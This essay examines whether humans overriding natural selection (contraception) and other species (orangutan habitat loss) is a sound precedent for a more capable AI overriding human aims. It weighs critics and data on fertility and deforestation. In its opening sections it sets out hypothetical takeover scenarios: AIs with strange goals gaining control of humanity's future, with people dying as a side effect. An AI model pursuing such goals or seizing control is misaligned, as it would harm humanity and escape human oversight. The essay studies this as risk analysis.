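# Humans Overriding Evolution and Other Species as a Precedent for Stronger AI

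## Optimizers, targets and the argument from precedent

Humans have reshaped the Earth more than any other animal, and much of that change goes against what other species seek and what natural selection favours. People use contraception, clear the forests where orangutans live, raise chickens by the billion and have replaced most working horses with engines. They also protect some species they once hunted, including whales. Writers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence treat this record as a precedent. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if such an AI pursued different aims from humans, it would do to human aims roughly what humans did to the aims of other apes.

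Many of these writers call people, animals, evolution and machines optimizers. Part of the disagreement is over whether it makes sense to say that evolution or a computer program aims at anything.

### What counts as an optimizer

An optimizer is anything that reliably pushes outcomes towards some states over others, whether or not it has a mind. Its target is the set of outcomes it pushes towards. A rock rolling downhill isn't an optimizer, because the first ravine stops it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrast the rock with an imaginary object that changes course at every ravine and always reaches the bottom, which would make it an optimizer with low altitude as its target. The example comes from *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A thermostat is a real optimizer. It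 switches the heating on below 70°F and the cooling on above 74°F, which keeps a house between the two in most weather. It doesn't predict or learn, and if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running.

Animals go further, though some only slightly. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 on a digger wasp that leaves a cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she checks inside. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he could repeat this forty times. In another colony, a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver can hold something like a goal (stop the leak) and fetch different twigs when the first ones break. It takes more obstacles to stop an animal that is better at switching methods when one fails.

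An orangutan is a clear example of this flexible kind. It looks for fruit, mates and somewhere to sleep, and finds another way when one is blocked. It presumably has no view about the area of forest on Borneo or the survival of its species. Calling standing forest the orangutans' target is shorthand for saying that forest supplies what each of them wants.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes calling a process an optimizer when doing so is convenient, which is when its goals predict the result better than a study of its inner workings would. Someone who plays against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. A coin that always lands heads fails this test. As Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), "the coin always comes up heads" fully describes its behavior, and saying that it wants heads adds nothing.

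In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but he questions the earlier step of treating AI as though it had preferences. The definition alone can't settle that question, because it specifies what would count as an optimizer but not how reliably any particular AI pushes towards anything.

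### The sense in which evolution has a target

In natural selection, heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Because an organism's relatives carry many of the same genes, biologists use inclusive fitness, a measure of how much an organism's traits spread its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, set out the best-known result of this accounting, Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a costly act of help when

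$$c < rb$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is one half for siblings and one eighth for cousins. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a sister can raise three more comes out ahead, since 1 is less than 1.5. The same sacrifice for a cousin loses, since three eighths is less than 1.

Wild and West call it an "incredibly useful approximation" that selection makes organisms look as if someone had designed them to maximize fitness. The "as if" is deliberate, and biologists still argue over which quantity organisms appear to maximize. Wild and West wrote their paper to defend inclusive fitness against colleagues who want to replace it. Many biologists find talk of goals too useful to give up. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends it even for single genes,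 drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Dennett's method is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. These predictions can be correct even for a gene, which has no beliefs.

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent, as when a botanist explains a cactus's spines as its way of keeping herbivores off, from treating selection itself as an agent. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha finds talk of organisms as agents mostly justified, because an organism's traits generally evolved to serve one overall goal. He finds that talk of selection as an agent often leads to confusion, and he sees no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. So "the target of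 evolution" is a less precise phrase than "the target of an orangutan", and arguments that rely on it are less precise too.

Yudkowsky concedes much of this. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats natural selection and human intelligence as processes that hit very small targets in a large space of possibilities. He calls this an approximation, because neither evolution nor humans have a consistent utility function, a single scale for scoring every outcome. For example, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. A population going round that circle isn't climbing any ranking, and in *Optimization* Yudkowsky doesn't call such cases optimization. Gene pools can also evolve all the way to extinction. People want security until they have it and then want adventure. Humans are also billions of individuals who often work against each other, so it is a simplification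 to write that humans as a whole pursue anything. Yudkowsky still maintains that both processes do the same kind of work, producing designs that would almost never arise by chance.

### Measuring optimization power

In two 2008 essays, Yudkowsky shows how to put a number on "almost never", at least in principle. His method is to list the possible outcomes, rank them by the optimizer's preferences, and count how many rank at least as high as the outcome that happened.

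$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{all possible outcomes}}{\text{outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached}}$$

The result is measured in bits. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random draw would have done as well, so at 20 bits that chance is about one in a million.

Suppose that each of ten hectares of land can be either forest or plantation, which gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible states. A farmer wants as much plantation as possible, while the apes that live there do better with more forest. The farmer plants all ten hectares. No other state is as good for the farmer, who therefore scores $\log_2(1024/1)$ = 10 bits. This is the worst state for the apes, so all 1,024 states are at least as good for them, and they score $\log_2(1024/1024)$ = 0 bits.

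In a variant of this example, the farmer and the machinery are the same and only the target differs. Three hectares of plantation are enough, and any more add nothing. Of the 1,024 states, 968 contain at least three planted hectares, so a farmer who plants three fully meets the target with a score of $\log_2(1024/968)$, or 0.08 bits. The apes keep seven hectares of forest. There are 176 states with at least seven (120 with exactly seven, 45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), which gives the apes a score of $\log_2(1024/176)$, or 2.54 bits.

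The farmer is equally strong in both cases, so what happens to the apes depends on the farmer's targets as well as on relative power. But a modest target offers them limited protection. A farmer who needs three hectares is indifferent between planting three and planting ten, and so has no preference for sparing the other seven. Those seven survive because planting takes work and the farmer stops when the target is met. Several modest targets can also exceed the land available. Four such farmers need twelve hectares, and there are only ten.

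In the second case, the apes score thirty times as many bits as the farmer, even though the farmer decided everything. Bits measure how demanding a target was and how nearly the outcome met it, but they don't rank optimizers with different targets. A plainer definition works better for that: of two optimizers acting on the same part of the world, the stronger is the one that more often gets the outcome it is aiming for. To override another optimizer is to move an outcome away from that optimizer's target, on purpose or as a side effect. A farmer who plants all ten hectares overrides the apes, whether or not the farmer has any opinion about them.

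The score also depends on how one describes the possibilities. If the same land is divided into a hundred plots instead of ten, the farmer who plants every plot scores 100 bits instead of 10 for felling the same trees. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as whether it rained on Tuesday, doesn't change the score, because it doubles both numbers in the fraction. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seemed to be mostly a function of the size of the problem space, and the complaint is fair for cases like the farmer's.

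A related difficulty is that counting all 1,024 states equally assumes each would have been equally likely without an optimizer. In fact, the land would all have been forest, so the equal count would have given the apes 10 bits before the farmer arrived, even though they had done nothing. Yudkowsky asks for a measure that reflects how likely each outcome was without optimization. That fixes the problem in principle, since standing forest now earns the apes about 0 bits, but it requires knowing what would have happened without an optimizer.

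The formula doesn't account for the number of attempts, the time or the money used. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that the "best" algorithm would then usually be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. Yudkowsky's answer is to keep the measure and divide by the resources used, which makes intelligence efficient optimization. This is why he can call evolution stupid by human standards while admitting that nobody can yet build a butterfly. The distinction matters a great deal for defining intelligence but much less for what happens to the apes, who lose their forest whether the farmer clearing it succeeds through intelligence or through greater resources.

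Yudkowsky also accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. Nobody could justify a specific number of bits for what humans have done to Borneo, for example. The measure is still useful because applying it requires asking which outcomes were possible, who ranked them and how, and what would have happened otherwise.

### The precedent argument

The argument from precedent can now go into numbered form.

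1. Over much of the Earth, humans became a stronger optimizer than natural selection and than other animals.
2. Where human targets conflicted with theirs, humans overrode them, often as a side effect.
3. The gap in power and the conflict of targets brought this about, and not some peculiarity of humans.
4. People may build an AI that is a stronger optimizer than humanity.
5. That AI's targets would conflict with human ones.
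6. Therefore that AI would override human targets.

The first two premises are about history, and premise 3 applies that history to machines. The ten-hectare example clarifies what "conflict" means. Both farmers want something other than what the apes want, but only one of them wants it without limit. Premise 5 therefore holds only if an AI's targets compete with human ones for the same things and satisfying the AI's targets leaves too little for humans. A difference in targets is not enough.

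Premises 1 and 2 combine two different histories. One is the history of humans and evolution, in which a product escapes the process that made it. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) uses the example of sweetness. Prehistoric people who enjoyed sugar were more likely to find energy-rich food and survive, so selection left their descendants with a taste for sugar. Those descendants then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. If training shapes an AI in a similar way, by rewarding results, the AI may end up with targets that matched those results only under training conditions. This history is evidence for premise 5.

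In the history of humans and other species, a stronger party displaces a weaker one. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, other things equal, but people clear the orangutans' forests anyway because they want the land. This is evidence about what happens once the two parties' interests conflict. It can't show where an AI's targets would come from, because orangutans didn't make humans the way humans make AI.

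Either precedent could be misleading even if the other held up. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure, the number of copies of their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *A lot of people want kids* that people pursue things like love and family and hardly care about genes as such. If humans have stayed aligned with evolution's target, premise 5 would lose its main historical support, but the precedent of humans overriding other species, such as orangutans, would still stand.

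In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes the history of life as a history of optimizers, with human brains as a recent and abrupt change. He warns that his extrapolation to AI is "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the comparison with other species its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". As given in Information Matters, the problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence.

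This point about dependence is weaker than step 6, because a species can live at another's discretion and still do reasonably well. Russell doesn't treat the gorillas' position as a forecast. When the journalist Danny Fortson suggested to him that superior machines would hardly go on working for the gorillas, Russell, by Fortson's account, declined to assume that machines would act as humans have acted towards other species. His proposal is aimed at premise 5. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he argues that engineers must stop building machines that optimize a fixed objective, since nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly.

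The premises of Richard Ngo's "second species" argument, from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), don't mention animals. He argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and that those goals will conflict with human ones, so the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. In his conclusion, Ngo is most confident in the first premise and least confident in the second, and he acknowledges that his arguments about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism.

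Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution to argue that AIs will acquire strange targets, then uses the orangutans to argue that an AI can do harm without malice. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Such AIs are like the farmer who plants all ten hectares. The book's argument therefore requires both that AIs have strange targets and that their demand for resources isn't satisfied early.

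Carlsmith (2021) shares much of the worry about stronger AI, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he calls the argument from human dominance over chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". His main reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people can steer much of how they build AI. As a counterexample to premise 3, he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might well fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that raw intelligence does not fully explain human power either.

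Yudkowsky's essay offers material for a reply. He argues that, unlike evolution, animal brains before humans could not produce a wide range of designs (a beaver can't work out how to build a hive), and what they learned was lost when the animal died. Human brains can design many kinds of things, and language and writing let people build on what earlier generations learned. On this view, the chimpanzee's advantage over the mouse never grew into control because it was limited to one lifetime and a few kinds of task. The reply keeps premise 3 but narrows it to leads in abilities that are general and that accumulate, since a lead in cleverness alone may change very little.

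## Contraception and the target of natural selection

Contraception is the standard example of humans escaping the process that made them. For nearly all of the human past, people who wanted sex usually ended up with children, so natural selection could spread a desire for sex without spreading any interest in genes. Condoms and the pill now let people have sex without having children. People use them to get what they want, and if contraception overrides the target of natural selection, it does so as a side effect.

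The example matters to the precedent argument because selection produced those wants. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that cares about friendliness only in the way humans care about genetic fitness. They predict that it would eventually invent an equivalent of birth control that satisfied its own version of friendliness but was worthless to people. Some critics reply that humans are still doing what selection built them to do, while others reply that selection never had a target.

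### How the drives came apart from reproduction

Selection can spread variants that make some things feel good and others feel bad, but it can't give an animal with no concept of genes a goal like "spread these genes." In humans, it produced desires for sex, status and wealth, and a strong attachment to one's children, among other things. On average, each of these used to lead to more surviving descendants.

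Contraception changes the effects of all three drives. It separates sex from pregnancy, so people can spend ten years on a degree and a career before having a first child. Parents can also stop at two children and give each one more money and attention than they could give each of five. The drives are as strong as before, but people who act on them now leave fewer descendants.

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) summarizes the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory of how status affects family size. In his theory, people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against those goals, because wealth and status closely predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, nearly every child survives, few people are too poor to have any, and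 the labour market gives parents many more ways to spend on a child's prospects. The same evolved psychology then leads parents to have few children and spend heavily on each, even if the spending doesn't increase the number of descendants.

People limited their families long before the pill. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, notes that something like the condom is at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. The anthropologist David Lancy, in *The Anthropology of Childhood*, describes foraging peoples who killed or abandoned infants they could not carry or feed, and farmers who tended to want more children because children could work. People have long weighed children against other things. Modern contraception made it much easier to avoid having a child, which had once required abstinence, unreliable methods, or killing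 or abandoning an infant.

### Fertility and contraceptive use today

The 2024 edition of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, which is still the current one, puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the 1950 average at about 5 and reports that two thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below two births per woman. A rich country needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its population steady without migration.

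In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say the world as a whole has probably already dropped below replacement. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* explains. They expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

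Nearly 78 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy in 2024 used a modern method of contraception, while more than 250 million did not, according to UN estimates in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023) counts 874 million users among the world's 1.9 billion women of that age in 2021. The number of users has doubled since 1990, according to Global Issues' *Around 224 million women still don’t access family planning* (2025), though some of that increase is due to population growth.

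These figures do not show that contraceptives caused the fall in births. Contraception is better understood as the means by which people act on a preference for fewer children, whatever produced that preference. The Swedes whom Goodman and colleagues studied were born between 1915 and 1929 and averaged 1.7 children each, and most of the parents among them started their families before the pill went on sale. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, a pattern they say none of the usual explanations can account for. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none.

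### Whether small families pay off later

Low fertility might not override natural selection. Suppose a couple with two children can afford to set both up so well that each has three children of their own, while a couple with four children can't, and each of the four has only one. The first couple ends up with six grandchildren and the second with four. If modern families work like this, people who limit themselves to two children pass on more of their genes than they would with larger families, which is possible according to several formal models in evolutionary biology.

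The economist Jason Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that spending more on each child can raise fitness only if it leads to more children in some later generation. Most people would consider a line of well-educated descendants who each have one child a success, but its fitness is low.

Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and their colleagues tested the idea in 1995 with data from 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

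This was suggestive, but the study covered only men, followed only one further generation, and used what Goodman and colleagues call opportunistic sampling. Kaplan's explanation for the result is less certain than the result itself. In a later paper, *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues drew on data from the Albuquerque men and a national survey. They found a good deal of support for their theory but said the analyses weren't definitive tests, partly because they had run some of them before forming the hypotheses.

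The Swedish study is much stronger. Goodman and colleagues started with every live birth at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, which gave them 13,672 people after exclusions. National registers let them trace these people's biological descendants to the end of 2009, by which time some had great-great-grandchildren. The registers also supplied school marks, university entry, income, marriage and survival.

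Some of the younger descendants had not finished having children in 2009, so a simple count would have been misleading. The team instead estimated each person's long-term fitness as

$$\text{estimated fitness} = \sum_i r_i v_i$$

where the sum runs over the person's living descendants, $v_i$ is the number of further children that descendant $i$ could expect at 2009 Swedish birth and death rates, and $r_i$ is the descendant's relatedness to the original person (one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild, and so on). Take a woman with a daughter of sixty, a grandson who can expect one more child and a newborn great-granddaughter who can expect 1.9. The daughter adds nothing, the grandson adds 0.25 and the baby adds about 0.24, for a total of 0.49.

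Small families did bring worldly success. People from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families with seven or more, after adjustment for social class and other differences at birth. They were also much more likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. It was still detectable two generations later, but by then family size explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in education.

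None of this led to extra descendants. People from small families were no more likely to have surviving, married or fertile grandchildren. Among the original cohort, those who had more children had more grandchildren and higher estimated fitness. The relationship was close to a straight line, without flattening or bending downwards as it would have if moderate families were the best genetic strategy. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. Maximizing fitness would have required far more children than the 1.7 that people had on average.

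There are two objections to this conclusion. The first is that people chose their family sizes, and couples who had six children in 1950 may have been healthier or more religious than couples who had one, in ways that also gave them more grandchildren. A couple who wanted one child but had six might not have had as many. But this bias would have to be large to make a peak look like a straight line. The second is that the cohort comes from one part of one country with a generous welfare state, where a large family harms a child's prospects less than it might elsewhere.

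The measure covers only direct descendants, so it misses any help that people with few children gave to their relatives. But under Hamilton's rule, giving up a child benefits a person's genes only if it lets their brothers and sisters raise more than two extra children between them. Few people seem likely to manage that in a population where the average is 1.7 children. Low fertility therefore does not appear to benefit people's genes, at least in Sweden and probably in similar countries.

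### The dispute over whether humans failed evolution

The Swedish result shows that people leave fewer descendants than they could. Writers on AI mostly argue about whether this amounts to a failure, which the result doesn't settle.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that hardly anyone tries to maximize the spread of their genes. Sperm and egg banks pay their donors, but someone whose main aim was to have genetic descendants would gladly pay the bank. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for the chance to donate. Most tyrants could have fathered thousands of children but didn't. Many people want children, but those who want two stop at two instead of having as many as possible.

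Cannell accepts most of this but thinks it is irrelevant. For him, only the number of gene copies matters, and by that measure humans score more than 10,000 where a typical great ape species scores 1. Total failure would be extinction, a score of zero, and he points out that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier species that stopped reproducing because it became too intelligent. He adds that some people consciously want many descendants, and that their genes would spread if the other drives failed too often.

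A commenter on Cannell's essay objected that selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not their total number of copies rises. In a forest of low bushes, for example, a mutation might make a few plants grow trunks. The tall plants shade their neighbours and leave more seedlings, so the mutation spreads. Once every plant has a trunk, none gets extra light but all spend energy on wood, and the forest produces fewer seeds than before, even though selection favoured trunks at every step. Cannell answers that, on the relative measure, a gene that spread to every member of a species while cutting it from a million individuals to ten would get a perfect score, which he thinks nobody would call success.

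It would be a strange success, but relative frequency is still a better description than total numbers of what selection reliably pushes towards. The eight billion people alive today are therefore little evidence about whether contraception goes against what selection pushes towards. A gene that makes people want one child becomes less common relative to a gene that makes them want four, whether the species numbers eight billion or eight thousand.

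Part of Cannell's argument still holds. Humans have long pursued things other than fitness and are nowhere near extinction, so a mismatch between what a process selects for and what its product pursues doesn't have to end in a score of zero. This is because people want food, safety and living children, and agriculture and medicine gave them more of all three, which also happened to increase their numbers. For most of that history, getting what they wanted also helped spread their genes. Human wants and genetic success have diverged for a few generations at most, too short a time to show how far apart they will go.

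A more basic objection is that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours something and was never a target. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including Darwinian and inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be read as the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Moth breeding illustrates the objection. If a breeder who likes pale moths lets mostly pale ones mate, the genes for paleness have the highest fitness. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and it seems odd to say the target is fitness, which measures how strongly paleness is selected. Something similar happened to England's peppered moths in the wild. Dark moths became common where factory soot blackened the trees, because birds overlooked them, and pale ones came back when the air cleared. On this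 view, selection favours different traits at different times, and in humans it favoured sex, curiosity, status and the care of children, all of which people still want. Those who have fewer children because they also want other things are following the mixture of desires that selection gave them.

This objection holds for the breeder but is weaker for the wild moths. Soot determined which colour did better, but in both periods the moths that spread were the ones that left more surviving offspring. That is close to true by definition, which is a good reason not to treat leaving more offspring as an aim. But the argument about AI doesn't require an aim. It requires that selection spread a drive because of one of the drive's consequences, and that the drive persisted after that consequence stopped. The sex drive fits that description whether or not fitness was ever a target.

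The objection also draws attention to parental care, a drive that contraception has left largely intact. Selection favoured people who cared for their children, and people in modern societies still care for theirs, often at enormous expense. People can choose whichever precedent for AI they want, a hopeful one in parental care or a worrying one in the sex drive. Which drive a trained AI resembles more depends on how training works, and some critics, including Quintin Pope, think training differs too much from evolution for us to learn much from either.

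### Replacing DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to argue that people care little about genes as such. In it, a future treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness, lives much longer and keeps the same personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have the treatment, and that nearly everyone would take it once it was cheap and reliable.

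*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay written partly in response, says that this confuses two meanings of "gene". One is a stretch of DNA, and the other, an older sense that comes from Gregor Mendel, is a unit of heredity that passes a trait from parent to child. Selection acts on the second. If it favored copies of the molecule, animals would fill their cells with spare genomes, since DNA takes very few resources to make. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nucleus. On this account, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits and then ask whether they care about genes, because passing on genes means passing on traits.

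The essay also claims that most people want a future with many people like themselves in body and mind, and so are at least somewhat aligned with selection. It suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people who put more effort into having babies might never have built an industrial civilization. One commenter asked how anybody could measure this, and thought the rate of baby production was a better guide, since it is "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum". The Swedish data fit that description well. They show that people in an industrial society who had more children ended up with more descendants, but they can't settle whether a stronger urge to reproduce would have prevented industrial civilization.

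The point about Mendel is correct, and it exposes a gap in the thought experiment, which leaves open what the treated children pass on. If the new machinery copies each parent's traits as faithfully as DNA did, selection continues as before with a different molecule. But if everyone gets the same standard machinery, and children resemble their parents only because their parents raised them, then parents who accept the treatment have given up their genes in Mendel's sense too. Many people might accept that for a healthy child, and adoptive parents already love children who carry none of their genetic variants. Still, plenty of people try hard to have a biological child before they consider adoption, so the universal enthusiasm that Yudkowsky and Soares expect is less certain in this version.

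With that repair, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that most people may not want to maximize their fitness, and accepts the weak conclusion that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that aims at something else. Contraception is good evidence for that conclusion. It gives some support to the premise that an AI's goals would conflict with human ones, because it shows that selecting for results doesn't guarantee a mind that wants them. It gives less support to the idea that the mismatch would be ruinous, since human fertility has fallen to about replacement level rather than to zero.

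### Whether selection will reverse the decline

Yudkowsky and Soares expect human desires and genetic fitness to diverge further as technology improves. But contraception does not stop natural selection, and may even strengthen it, because when nearly everyone survives to adulthood, differences in genetic fitness come mostly from how many children people have.

Take five couples who have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children. The average couple has two. But the ten children mostly grew up in the larger families, and the average child comes from a family of three. If family size is partly heritable, the next generation will lean towards larger families. The standard formula for this, the breeder's equation, is

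$$R = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is the gap between the family the average child comes from and the family the average couple has (here 3 − 2 = 1), $h^2$ is the heritability of family size, meaning the share of its variation that comes from genes with additive effects, and $R$ is the change from one generation to the next. With a heritability of 0.1, average family size rises from 2 to 2.1 in a generation. With 0.2 it rises to 2.2. These are small steps, but they add up if nothing else changes.

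In 2019 Jason Collins and the economist Lionel Page built this effect into the UN's population forecasts. The UN's model assumed that fertility in countries that had already shifted to small families would settle near a long-term level. Collins and Page instead let children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In their model, fertility in these countries rises again, and world population grows larger than the UN expected. They concluded that world population is unlikely to stabilize in the foreseeable future.

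Geneticists have since found some of the variants such a model requires. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues reported 43 regions of the genome associated with how many children people had or whether they had any, using data on about 786,000 people of European ancestry. Each region has a tiny effect. The Swedish study has no genetic data, but in it, people from families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two. That hints at a genetic influence, though upbringing could explain it as easily.

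A 2017 study by Augustine Kong and colleagues measured natural selection in Iceland. The team scored people on many genetic variants linked to staying longer in education and compared the scores with the reproductive histories of about 109,000 Icelanders. People with higher scores had children later and had fewer of them. The effect was stronger in women, and it remained after the team adjusted for people's actual schooling. Among roughly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

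At that rate, the score would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast, in which case the same decline would take 330 to 500 years. Evolutionary biologists would call either rate fast. The decline had no visible effect on Icelandic schooling, which expanded greatly over the same eighty years.

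Later work suggests that the direction of selection is less simple. In 2022, David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui examined 33 genetic scores in about 410,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Scores that predicted better health, more education and higher earnings were mostly associated with having fewer children, as in Iceland. But the pattern was concentrated among poorer people and younger parents, and it reversed among people who became parents late. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* reports the opposite of what the Icelandic results might suggest. Among brothers who took the army's conscription tests, those with the lowest scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an average score, and those with the highest had 0.14 more. The studies don't contradict each other, because the Swedish one measured test scores rather than genes for education,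 and only in men. But they don't show that modern selection works steadily against intelligence.

The larger doubt about a recovery is whether conditions will stay stable long enough for it to happen. World fertility fell by about one birth per woman between 1990 and 2024, roughly one generation. Selection in the five-couple example raises it by 0.1 or 0.2 in the same time. Geruso and Spears looked at the number of children women have over their whole lives, which is less sensitive than annual birth rates to changes in when people have children. Where that number has fallen low, it has not come back up, and they conclude that low fertility is likely to persist for a long time. A recovery driven by genes would be too slow to show up in their data yet, so this doesn't refute Collins and Page, but nobody has seen the rebound that Collins and Page's model predicts.

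The traits that selection favours can also change before they spread. Carelessness with contraceptives can raise a person's fertility when the main options are condoms and daily pills, but it has much less effect once long-lasting implants are common. A direct desire for children would raise fertility more reliably as contraceptives change, and if it spread, humans would come closer to wanting what selection favours. That would take many generations, during which people may also begin to choose their children's genes for their own reasons, such as health.

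## Orangutans and the loss of their forests

Unlike natural selection, which produced the people who use contraception, orangutans had no part in producing the people who clear their forests. Humans and orangutans just need the same land. Yudkowsky and Soares use orangutans as their example of harm done as a side effect, without malice. Forest clearance on Borneo fits that description well, but people there have also killed tens of thousands of orangutans on purpose, most often to eat them.

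### What orangutans need and who else wants it

A Bornean orangutan spends much of its life alone, ranges over a large area and depends on the forest for food. In many upland forests, most trees fruit together in occasional bumper years and produce much less in between. Peat swamps supply food more steadily, which is probably why they hold some of the highest densities of orangutans on Sumatra, according to Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026).

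Orangutans have the longest gap between births of any land mammal (Mongabay, *Bornean orangutan declared critically endangered as forests shrink*, 2016). Massingham, Meijaard and colleagues (2023), in *Killing of orangutans in Kalimantan*, put the average at 8.2 years. A hundred adults, half of them female, would therefore have about six infants a year. These births have to make up for every death, whether from age, illness, accident or people. Massingham and colleagues cite estimates that killing 1 per cent of adults a year in poor habitat, or 2 per cent in good habitat, will drive a population to extinction.

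In 2012, *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* reported how land in the orangutans' range on Borneo was allocated. Logging companies had concessions over 29 per cent of the range, oil-palm companies over 19 per cent and timber plantations over 6 per cent. Another 22 per cent was in protected areas, and the remaining 24 per cent was neither protected nor under concession.

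Some of these uses harm orangutans much more than others. Orangutans can live in a forest where a logging company has taken only the valuable trees, but an oil-palm grower replaces the forest altogether. Miners want the minerals under the forest, and by 2012 they were developing many concessions in Borneo's forested interior. If the plantation companies cleared their concessions and the unprotected land outside concessions were also deforested, orangutans would lose 49 per cent of their range.

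Borneo lost between 30 and 39 per cent of its forest from 1973 to 2010, according to figures in Bower's *In Borneo, hunting emerges as a key threat to endangered orangutans* and *Changes to Sabah’s orangutan population in recent times*. Between 2001 and 2016, people cleared an average of 350,000 hectares a year, according to WGBH's *Borneo has lost 100,000 orangutans since 1999* (2018). The rate has dropped considerably since 2015. Massingham and colleagues report that nearly half of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of the island, was still forested in 2019.

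### How many orangutans Borneo has lost

Orangutans are hard to see, so researchers count the nests that they build in trees to sleep in. They convert nests to apes with the formula

$$D = \frac{N}{p \, r \, t}$$

where $D$ is the number of orangutans per square kilometre, $N$ is the number of nests per square kilometre, $p$ is the share of orangutans that build nests, $r$ is the number of nests each builder makes per day, and $t$ is the number of days a nest lasts. Hadi, Siregar and colleagues (2026), in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, use 0.89 for $p$ and 1.8 for $r$. In one type of lowland forest, where they assume that a nest lasts 194 days, 311 nests mean one orangutan. In peat swamp, where they assume 285 days, it takes 456. A team that used the wrong one of these two figures would be out by a third or more.

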